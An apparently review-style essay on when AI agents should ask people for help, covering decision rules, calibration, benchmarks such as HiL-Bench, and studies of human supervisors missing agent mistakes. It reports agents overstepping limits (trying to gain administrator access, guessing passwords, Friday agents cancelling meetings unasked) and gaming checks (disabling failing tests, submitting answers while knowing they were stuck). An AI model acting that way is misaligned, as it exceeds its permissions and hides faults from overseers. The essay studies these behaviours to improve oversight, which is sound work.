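A person may be too busy to answer an agent's question immediately, and how much the question disrupts her work depends partly on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites Adamczyk and Bailey's finding that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task. Horvitz found that people took longer to want scheduling help after opening a long message than a short one, so he had LookOut wait longer before offering help with long messages. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a while.

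Withdrawing is harmless if the question is about an optional calendar entry, but not if other people are waiting for a decision. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes agents called Friday that helped a research group at the University of Southern California for more than six months. One of Friday's jobs was to decide whether its user would be on time for a meeting. The first version learned from past choices when to leave that decision to the user. After doing so, it waited indefinitely for a reply while the other people sat in the meeting room.

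The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One agent then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third delayed the same meeting almost fifty times, by five minutes each time.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a planned sequence, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. In the strategy H(5)A, the human has control for five minutes, and then the agent decides. A strategy can also include a step that allows more time for the decision, such as moving the meeting back 15 minutes, though this inconveniences everybody else. For each moment at which an answer might arrive, the agent takes the expected quality of the decision, subtracts the harm caused by waiting until then, and multiplies the result by the probability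 of an answer arriving at that moment. It does the same for the time after it takes control back, using its own decision quality, and picks the strategy with the highest total.

The worked example shows what was wrong with the five-minute rule. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the perfect reviewer answers in time, and ignore any loss from waiting. If the agent is 95% sure, asking and then acting alone after a time-out is worth 0.6 × 9.5 + 0.4 × 5 − 2 = 5.7, which is better than the 5 it would get by acting at once. If it is 80% sure, this is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × (−10) − 2 = −1.2, which is worse than neither asking nor acting. Asking and then giving up after a time-out is worth 2.8. So the agent should ask in both cases, but if nobody answers in time, it should act if it is 95% sure and give up if it is 80% sure.

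This also applies to AutoGen's automatic replies on behalf of an absent user. A user who doesn't reply may just be at lunch, so their silence isn't evidence that the action is right. A time-out should make an agent more willing to act only to the extent that delay itself does harm. Scerri and colleagues report that their later version made sensible decisions over several months. They also found that users wanted some say in those decisions, and let them forbid particular actions or insist on being consulted.

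### Several agents and one person

When one manager supervises several agents, a question from one can delay her reply to another. Wang and colleagues model this situation. Each agent is missing one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time the manager will accept, and old records may or may not contain it. In each period, an agent can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or ask the manager. She is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. After asking, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

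For a single agent with no other work left, the best policy consists of two thresholds on the number of failed searches. One determines when it should ask. The other determines when it should stop searching while it waits for a reply. After asking, another search is worthwhile in a period when the manager is unavailable if:

*q* × (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the next search succeeds, which falls with each failed search. *η* is the cost of the manager's time in answering, *w* is the cost of each period of delay, *a* is the chance that she is available in a given period, and *c* is the cost of a search. If a search succeeds, the manager doesn't have to answer and the agent avoids an average wait of 1/*a* periods.

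This formula leaves out the cost of notifying the manager because the agent has already incurred it. Before asking, the agent can still avoid that cost, so there are separate thresholds for before and after asking. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that has asked should keep searching until it has failed five times. An agent that hasn't asked should do so before searching if the notification cost is low, after three failures if it is 8 (eight times the cost of her answering), and after six if it is 60.

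An agent with other useful work may need to ask sooner than one without, because it can do that work while waiting for an answer but not while searching for one. In another example, adding one unit of work raises the probability that the manager has to answer a question from 50% to 75%, even though the agent behaves optimally in both cases. An agent that asks few questions is therefore not necessarily well designed.

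When several agents have questions for one manager, no method that scores each question separately can always find the best order for answering them. Wang and colleagues give an example with an urgent task A, whose answer is probably in the records, and a less urgent task B, whose answer probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the manager should answer A first. If a third task appears that only she can resolve, she should answer B first and let A's agent search the records, because that agent will probably find the answer without her.

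The proposed policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other and adds up these estimates. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07% above the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules for when to ask. Most of that advantage comes from planning each task sensibly. A policy that did so but ignored competition for the manager's attention had a cost only about 1% higher, though the difference grew to 12% with 48 tasks. A trial in which language models did the work used a scripted human and ten sets of tasks per setting, and its results varied too widely to add much evidence.

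The model leaves out the choice this section began with. Its agents never act on a guess and always get correct answers, so it can't be used to determine when an agent should go ahead without asking. It does help determine the cost of a question. If a question costs 2 in the manager's time and 2 more by delaying another agent, the cost in the worked example becomes 4, and the range in which an agent should ask a perfect reviewer narrows from 20–97.8% to 40–95.6%.

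### Deferring to a stronger model

An agent can also get help from another AI model. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, considers a small, cheap model that can hand a problem to a larger one partway through its answer. The choice is similar to deciding whether to ask a person, except that the small model doesn't have the option of doing nothing.

As it writes, the small model keeps updating its estimate of the probability that its finished answer will be right. If it has to choose between handing over now and finishing by itself, it should hand over when that probability is below:

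*q* − *γ*/*L* + (remaining steps × *κ*)/*L*

In this formula, *q* is the chance that the larger model is right, *γ* is the penalty for handing over, *L* the penalty for a wrong answer and *κ* the penalty for each further step. If the larger model is right 90% of the time and the penalty for handing over is 15% of the penalty for a wrong answer, the threshold at the last step is 75%.

The formula leaves out a third option, writing a little more before deciding. Each step gives the model more evidence about how well it is doing. In Shaikh's simulation, the simple formula made the model hand over 62% of problems after the first token (a word or part of one), when it had almost no evidence. The optimal policy, calculated backwards from the last step, kept the threshold between 2% and 8% until the end and then raised it to 75%. This policy handed over 40% of problems and got 96% right, compared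 with 93% for the simple formula.

These figures come from artificial data that satisfy the theory's assumptions. The one test on real models used a pair of small coding models and 257 short programming tasks. Handing a task to the larger model partway through reached about 75% accuracy with 30% fewer tokens than waiting for the smaller model to finish. But the test used a single fixed threshold, not the optimal policy. It also counted tokens from the two models equally, so Shaikh overstates the result in saying that the improvement needed essentially no extra computing.

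### When the agent's confidence is wrong

All of these rules require the agent to know how likely it is to be right. An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match its results, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% sure. In the worked example, an agent that says 99% when the true figure is 90% acts alone and gains nothing on average, whereas asking a perfect reviewer would have gained it 7. An agent that says 90% when the true figure is 99% asks needlessly and gains 7.9 instead of 9. In this example, overconfidence therefore loses 7 on average, compared with 1.1 for underconfidence.

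Overconfidence also undermines the more elaborate methods. Dong and colleagues' agent gets its probabilities from the language model. If the model puts nearly all its probability on one reading of a request, the agent will calculate that questions have almost no value, because no answer is likely to change what it does. The robot in the off-switch game has less reason to wait as it becomes more certain, whether or not the certainty is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

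Time-outs have the same weakness. An agent that puts its chance of being right at 95% will act when nobody replies, expecting its strategy to be worth 5.7. If the true chance is 80%, the strategy is worth −1.2. The agent may also misjudge other people, for example by expecting a reply too soon. When Wang and colleagues gave their policy wrong estimates of the manager's availability and of the chances of finding an answer, the average cost stayed within 1% of the optimum, but the worst case was about 10% above it. Their model excludes the possibility that an agent mistakes an outdated document for the right one, so they didn't test it. Such an agent would stop searching, withdraw its question and carry on with the wrong information.

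Shaikh examines the problem most directly and proves that, at the threshold given by the simple formula, the average loss from miscalibration is at most *L* times the average error in the small model's estimate. In the simulation, he made some of the problems the small model would get wrong look like ones it would get right. When he disguised 30% of its failures this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model asked for help on 37% of problems instead of 47%. No choice of threshold can fix this, because the disguised failures look the same as successes.

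Good calibration isn't enough either, because a well-calibrated agent may still be unable to tell its good decisions from its bad ones. An agent that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every action is perfectly calibrated, but under the rule it has to ask about everything, for an average value of 7. Another agent is also right 90% of the time, but correctly estimates a 99% chance of being right on four fifths of its actions and a 54% chance on the rest. It acts alone on the first group and asks about the second, for an average value of 7.88 and a fifth as many questions. Only tests can establish whether real agents can make this distinction.

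## How well do agents judge when to involve a person?

In tests from 2026, agents that lacked essential information often guessed when they could have asked, and agents that had reached a dead end often kept trying. Better tools, instructions and training all helped, but how much they helped varied widely between models. Most of these tests used a simulated person. Researchers have also trained models to predict when real people will step in, but the results are much weaker than they appear from the headline figures.

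### Tasks with hidden gaps

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice that they lack information and ask for it. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks. In a database task, the agent answers a question by writing an SQL query. Trained annotators removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each task.

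About 42% of the gaps are missing values, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define quick. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request to filter for countries in the Middle East, which different users would list differently. The other 22% are contradictions. In one request, the user asks about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

The annotators rejected gaps that an experienced engineer could fill with a common default, such as three retries. The researchers also kept a task only if models almost always failed it when they had nobody to ask and at least one model usually passed it when given all the missing information.

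Most of the gaps become apparent only once the agent starts work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could see only the description of a database task, it resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could also explore the database. An agent therefore can't do well by asking all its questions at the start.

Another language model, Llama 3.3, stands in for the person and compares each of the agent's questions with a list of the gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the exact answer. Otherwise it gets only the words "irrelevant question". Llama accepted 91% of the questions that humans judged relevant. If its errors are independent, an agent that asks one relevant question about each of four gaps has about a 69% chance of getting all four answers at the first attempt, though it can rephrase a rejected question.

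This simulated person is stricter than most colleagues would be. It rejects broad questions and fills only one gap at a time, even if a question covers two. But it is always available and has no other work to interrupt.

### Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions with three measures:

Precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

Recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

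Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or about 14.5%, compared with an ordinary average of 44%.

The score discourages agents from asking about everything, but a higher Ask-F1 doesn't always mean a more useful agent. If an agent asks one good question about the same task and guesses the rest, it has 100% precision, 20% recall and an Ask-F1 of 33%. If another agent asks 50 questions and resolves all five gaps, its Ask-F1 is only 18%, but only this second agent can complete the task. Which agent is preferable depends on the burden of each question and the harm from an error. Unlike Ask-F1, the decision rules for asking account for both.

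### How the models did

Trinh and colleagues gave each model three attempts at every task and counted the task as passed if at least one attempt succeeded. In the "full" condition, the model had all the information from the start. In the "asking" condition, some information was missing and the model had to decide when to ask for it.

| Model | Database, full | Database, asking | Software, full | Software, asking | Ask-F1, database | Ask-F1, software |
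|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 32.1% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 44.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 57.5% | 29.9% |

(The paper's text gives the best asking results as 38% on database tasks and 12% on software, which doesn't quite match its own table.)

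The large fall in pass rates exaggerates how often the models misjudged a gap, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, independently, would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. It would have about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, which is close to the 39% that Opus 4.6 achieved. Recall is therefore a better guide than the pass rate to how often an agent recognises that it needs help.

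The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 asked an average of 1.7 questions per database task, but the tasks had four gaps on average, so it usually couldn't have passed even if every question had been perfect. Gemini asked 6.6, but only 36% were relevant. *HiL-Bench*, Scale's summary of the research (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), reports that Claude recognised it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment failures", in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up. That figure comes from nine of 20 failures on database tasks, all when Claude had nobody to ask. When Claude could ask, it did this in eight of 20 failures, which is better evidence of poor judgement, though the sample is still very small.

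Trinh and colleagues describe these patterns as stable "fingerprints" that training leaves on each family of models. Their later results make this doubtful. GPT-5.5 resolved 55% of the gaps in software tasks, twice as many as GPT-5.4, and passed 32% of those tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. Across both kinds of task, it passed 29% and had an Ask-F1 of 53%, the best of the ten models in the paper's full table. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27%, compared with 24% for Opus 4.6, but its Ask-F1 was slightly lower. The margins of error on the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, are about five percentage points either way, so the two Claude models are hard to tell apart.

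Newer versions of these models have since come out, and the GPT results changed so much with a single new version that the scores are a poor guide to the best current agents.

### The product around the model

All of these scores come from one research harness, in which the agent is told that a knowledgeable colleague is available. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) instead ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial and open-source coding products. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity each have a built-in way to ask the user a question, but the agents hardly used it. In some cases, the product discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code, so some failures to ask result from the designers' decisions rather than the model's poor judgement.

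The researchers then added a separate tool for asking questions and detailed instructions on when to use it. Codex, running GPT-5.5, passed 53% of tasks, up from 7%. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, passed only 15%, up from 3%. Codex improved with blunt instructions that it must ask or fail. Claude Code improved more with instructions not to skip a question just because the existing code seemed to imply the answer.

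These gains don't show that companies should adopt the instructions, because every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps. The benchmark therefore doesn't penalize an agent that has learned to expect gaps, but much everyday work has none that a person needs to fill. For example, a programmer whose code already makes the date order clear doesn't want her agent to ask about it. A fairer test would include tasks without gaps and count the questions agents ask about them.

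### Recognising a dead end

An agent may also need a person when something outside its control prevents it from finishing. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, on software repairs in which they had introduced faults into the computer's setup. Some faults cleared when the agent tried again, but six kinds needed outside help. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to edit a folder it didn't have permission to change. By the fifth step, it had seen its edit fail, checked who owned the folder and failed to change the permissions. It then tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test, and continued until it had used all 80 steps it was allowed.

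In 98.6% of runs where a fault needed outside help, the tool outputs contained enough evidence to show this, on average by about the eighth step. The agents then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34% of runs reached the 80-step limit. The researchers identified the evidence by matching each tool's output against fixed rules, so the 98.6% measures how often the evidence was available, not how often the model understood it.

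Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for passing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%. The share in which an agent attempted something unsafe after the evidence had appeared, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Agents in the original condition could stop and report that their work was unverified, so the lack of a way to stop doesn't explain why they persisted. Because the agents received the tool and the instructions together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

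The models also differed a great deal here. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never reached the step limit, even without the tool. With it, they made between two and four tool calls after the evidence had appeared, down from about 11. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a much smaller model, used the tool in only 20% of the runs that needed outside help. On a separate set of tasks, the researchers added a monitor that reminded Qwen to review its position after a telling series of errors. The reminders increased its calls for help from 16% of runs to 43%. A script removed the fault after each accepted call, and the share of successful repairs rose from 8% to 22%.

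Encouraging agents to call for help made a few give up too early. Terra handed over nine tasks it could have continued by retrying. Its success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, though a fall this size could be due to chance.

Stopping at the right time is useful only if the person can then take over. Terra, one of the models tested, judged that 74% of the agents' requests for help gave a person enough information to act on immediately. Nearly all the requests explained the fault and the help needed, but 36% left out some of what the agent had already done or checked. Terra gave its own requests the highest rating. It couldn't see which model had written each request, but it may still have favoured its own style.

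### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, to ask better questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. The reward did not depend on whether the model completed the task.

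This reward strongly encourages asking. In a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a wasted question loses only 0.1. A question therefore has a positive expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. Someone who values a user's time highly would want a larger penalty.

Elfeki and colleagues trained one version of a model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds. They report that when a version was tested on the kind of task it had trained on, Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points for database tasks and 17 for software tasks. Pass rates also rose. Training on one kind of task produced smaller gains on the other.

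Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. The transfer makes it unlikely that the model learned only facts about databases or software. But both kinds of task have three to five gaps and use Llama to simulate the person, so the model could also have learned to expect several gaps and to phrase questions in a form that Llama accepts. Testing the model on tasks with no gaps, or with real people answering, would help distinguish these explanations.

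The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations after it was trained on tasks that required follow-up questions. In those tasks, a simulated user withheld some information at first, so the model had to ask for it. The developers had to add penalties to reduce the unnecessary questions.

Training can also leave a model asking too few questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), researchers trained models to ask about details missing from a request. When the number of questions was fixed and the simulated user was patient, training raised the models' score for recovering those details by about 50 points. When the trained models could decide when to stop, they stopped too soon and missed information they could have obtained by asking more. Deciding what to ask and deciding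 whether to ask seem to be partly separate skills.

*CONTRA* (2026), an add-on for Claude Code, selects questions to ask the user without retraining the model. It generates possible questions about a programming request, writes programs based on different answers, and runs them. If the programs behave differently, the question becomes a candidate to ask. This applies the principle that a question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does. The method still depends on the model to generate the right question.

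### Predicting when a person will step in

HiL-Bench treats a question as justified if essential information is missing, whoever the user is. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to predict when a user would step in. They first collected CowCorpus, a record of 400 sessions in which 20 people used an agent for tasks on websites. Each person did the same ten tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten of their own choice. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, showed each action before taking it, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over.

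Participants sometimes stepped in because the agent chose the wrong button, repeated a useless action, or ignored a stated requirement, such as shoes under $100. They also helped when the agent met a choice they hadn't thought to specify, such as a brand of toothpaste, or couldn't operate a menu or other page element. Some took over to prevent a mistake they had seen before.

Guo and colleagues grouped the participants by how often they intervened, how much of the work they did, when they stepped in, and whether they gave control back.

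| Style | How the person intervenes |
|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely steps in |
| Hands-on | Steps in often, usually fairly late, and alternates with the agent |
| Collaborative | Steps in selectively and earlier, and consistently hands control back |
| Takeover | Steps in rarely and late, then tends to finish the job personally |

These descriptions are useful, but the researchers set the number of groups at four and had only 20 people to divide among them. All the participants were between 20 and 30 years old and familiar with AI agents. A larger sample might produce different groups.

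The researchers then trained two open models to predict, before each action by the agent, whether the user would intervene. They report that accuracy improved by "61.4–63.4%", meaning percentage points, from a very low starting point. The larger model, Gemma 27B, rose from 23.9% to 85.3%. Before training, it predicted an intervention at almost every step.

The trained Gemma was right 85.3% of the time, the same as a program that never predicts an intervention, since people intervened at only about one step in seven. The published figures imply that the 251 test steps included 37 interventions, of which Gemma correctly predicted eight and missed 29. It also raised eight false alarms, so it made 37 errors in total, as many as the program that never predicts an intervention.

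F1 is more informative here. It combines the share of predicted interventions that happened with the share of actual interventions that the model predicted.

| Method | Interventions predicted | F1 | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict an intervention | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Always predict one | 100% | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, untrained | 32.4% | 0.231 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, two examples and reasoning | 56.8% | 0.318 | 0.243 |
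| Gemma 27B, untrained | 91.9% | 0.264 | 0.187 |
| Gemma 27B, trained | 21.6% | 0.302 | 0.303 |

After training on CowCorpus, Gemma's F1 was only slightly higher than the score from predicting an intervention at every step. Gemini did a little better without that training when it was given two examples and allowed to reason before answering. Gemma's clearest advantage over the other models was in its timing score, but Claude's was nearly as good.

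The timing score for one intervention is:

σ(*c* − 0.2 × Σ*d*²) ÷ σ(1)

Here *c* is 1 if the model predicts an intervention at exactly the right step and 0 if it doesn't. Each *d* is the number of steps between an earlier false alarm and the intervention, and σ(*x*) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*). A perfect prediction scores 1. If the model also raises a false alarm two steps early, it scores 0.75. The formula gives 0.68 for a model that never predicts an intervention, but the paper reports zero. The researchers presumably applied a further rule to missed interventions, so the formula alone isn't enough to reproduce their results.

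Guo and colleagues also trained separate versions of the smaller model, LLaVA 8B, for three of the styles. They left out the hands-off group because its data contained no interventions. Two of the three versions scored best on timing for their own group. For the takeover group, the hands-on version did better, perhaps because the takeover data contained only 11 interventions. This is weak evidence that an agent could adapt to its user's habits.

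### Did users prefer the result?

The researchers built these predictions into PlowPilot, a browser agent that asks the user to step in only when it predicts they will want to. Its users rated it 36.8% higher on average than users had rated CowPilot, the earlier agent. The rest of the agent was unchanged, so Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement entirely to the predictions.

That conclusion is too strong for a study of 16 people. Only four of the original 20 participants came back, and they may have been the ones who liked the project most. The 12 new participants had never used CowPilot, so their ratings couldn't show whether they preferred PlowPilot. The researchers did not randomly assign users to the two agents. Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between new and returning users, so they combined the groups, but with only four returning users, the test could easily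 have missed one. For two of the six questions, they report only that *p* was above 0.01, so the difference could still be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

Users may also have liked PlowPilot because it interrupted them less, whether or not it chose the right moments. In the main test, the general version of LLaVA predicted an intervention at most about a tenth of steps. Comparing PlowPilot with an agent that asks equally often at random moments would show how much the timing matters.

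### Missing information and personal preference

The two approaches often call for a question at the same point. If a shopper hasn't named a brand of toothpaste, information is missing, and she is also likely to step in when the agent picks one. The approaches differ most for a user who never intervenes. An agent guided by perfect predictions of that user's behaviour would never ask a question, even if the request contained a contradiction that made success impossible. An agent that did well on HiL-Bench would ask about the contradiction.

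*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, suggests that agents need both kinds of judgement. In the survey, 65% had stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they requested. When instructions were ambiguous, which is the sort of gap that HiL-Bench tests, 57% wanted the agent to pause and check with them. This preference was more common among those who had stepped in over misunderstandings (66%) than among the rest (40%).

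Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy the developers gave agents in 11 activities, such as planning and testing. Differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities only 2.1%. This supports adapting agents to their users. But about 70% of the variation was unexplained, so a person's general habits would be only a rough guide to what she wants in a particular case. The developers were describing their own behavior, and the sample was not representative.

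It seems best for an agent to decide whether it needs help based on what information is missing and what harm is likely, and to decide how and when to ask based on what it knows about the user. A hands-off user might prefer one message with three questions to three separate interruptions, but she still has to answer them if the agent can't get the answers elsewhere.

Records of past interventions are also an unreliable guide to when an agent needs correction. A CowCorpus participant may have let an action go ahead because it was right or because she missed a mistake. In the training data, both cases count as steps where nobody needed to intervene. A model trained on this data could learn not to flag the mistakes that people tend to overlook.

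## Do people notice and correct an agent's mistakes?

When an agent guesses but should have asked, someone else has to notice any mistake, and people who supervise agents often don't. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people program with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. The participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 planted mistakes that the automatic checks missed, and they were usually confident in code that still contained a planted mistake. Engineers worried about the same problem in industrial plants and cockpits long before AI agents existed.

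### Why supervision gets harder as automation improves

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that once a computer controls a plant, the operator still has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. Bainbridge argued that only a person who is already controlling the process can do this well.

Faults are rare, which makes them harder to notice. Vigilance experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

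Operators also lose their skill when they only monitor a plant. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After months of only watching, an experienced operator may have become a beginner again, and has to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. Programmers may lose skill in a similar way. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and one felt that her coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything.

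Taking over also requires knowing what the system is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time, and neither does a programmer who returns from a break to find an agent two hundred steps into a job. When an expert system for a navigation task failed, users with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do, most likely because they had been receiving information passively instead of working with it.

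People stop checking an agent's work after a long period without trouble. One interviewee described examining an AI's work at first, then handing the work over after seeing that the AI was "doing a good job". This is often reasonable, since checking takes time and most of the work is fine. But it is risky, because a good record on familiar tasks is weak evidence of how the agent will do on an unfamiliar one.

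Bainbridge also pointed out that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An AI agent can hide a fault too, for example by disabling a failing test.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

If Bainbridge was right, more automation should improve results while the system works and worsen them when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where "DOA" means "degree of automation", Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In a typical experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times.

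Wickens and colleagues earlier combined 18 such experiments and found the predicted pattern. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely each outcome followed that ranking, on a scale from −1 (the outcome always falls as automation increases) to 1 (it always rises).

| Outcome | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
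| Performance by hand after it fails | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |

These correlations measure how consistent the direction was, not how much worse people became. More automation appeared to reduce awareness in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, showed no effect in four and increased it in two. The trade-off was strongest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, the step that Parasuraman and colleagues were most cautious about. AI agents choose actions by definition, so they are in the riskier category.

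Most of the participants in these studies were students, but Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' awareness rose as automation increased, and the researchers found none of the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure. They warned designers against applying results from simple tasks to complex work. Their earlier paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, questioned whether the existing data could support design decisions for complex work.

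Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the automated system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working, so it isn't surprising that more help from that system didn't make the crews worse at handling the valve. In the awareness test, the crews had to say which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. With only eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, the experiment might also have missed a real difference.

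The point about the valve seems decisive for AI agents, because the issue there is whether people notice the agent's own mistakes. But Wickens and colleagues concede that their 18 experiments included few professionals doing complex work, so the size of the effect in such work is still unknown.

### Supervising a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment is closer to how people use agents now. Each participant did six short Python tasks with an agent that edited the file directly. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a mistake that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a "silent" mistake, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and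 question the agent before handing in the work.

In a billing task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's balance but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, whereas rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

The researchers tracked how far each participant got with each silent mistake. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, so the table shows the two rounds separately.

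| What the participant did | Round 1 (36 mistakes) | Round 2 (35 mistakes) | Total (71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the mistake | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the mistake from that evidence | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it (including two found in other ways) | 10 | 18 | 28 |

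Nearly everyone checked something, but many of the checks could not have revealed the mistake. In 23 cases, participants only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its work without saying what to look for. In five others, they had the evidence but didn't understand what it meant. One successful participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether capital letters mattered, so they tested it themselves.

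Although these participants had the complete code and the full list of requirements, many had no idea what might be wrong. A plan or log gives a supervisor more to read, but more information would probably help most if it showed which requirements nobody had tested yet. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest this but did not try it.

### Confidence, time and experience

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent mistakes they failed to fix. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded. A supervisor's stated confidence is therefore a poor indicator of whether she has checked properly.

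Asking a user how thoroughly they checked may work a little better. Sixteen participants fixed only one of the two silent mistakes, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher, out of five, for the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings after finishing, and finding a mistake could itself make someone feel thorough.

Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the silent mistake, compared with 5.8 minutes on the others. The 10.8 minutes include time spent repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that people should simply take longer. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded (62%, compared with 43% when they failed), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged its supervisors by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward the wrong people. Eye movements,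 heart rate and breathing didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

Participants with more programming skill fixed a larger share of the silent mistakes their agents made. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. So although experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than new users in everyday use, they may not catch more of its errors.

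These rates affect whether an agent should ask for approval at all. If a reviewer stops 39% of errors, the overall rate here, then with the numbers from the earlier worked example, asking is the best choice only when the agent is between about 88% and 94% sure. At the beginners' rate of 17%, asking isn't worthwhile at any level of confidence. The comparison is rough because real errors include obvious ones that people catch more easily, and because the participants had to repair the code, not just reject it.

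### What the experiment leaves open

Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful, but the effect may have been brief. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent mistakes that came immediately after a visible failure, and one of the 11 that came after a visible failure followed by a task with correct code. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent mistakes before and after a visible failure.

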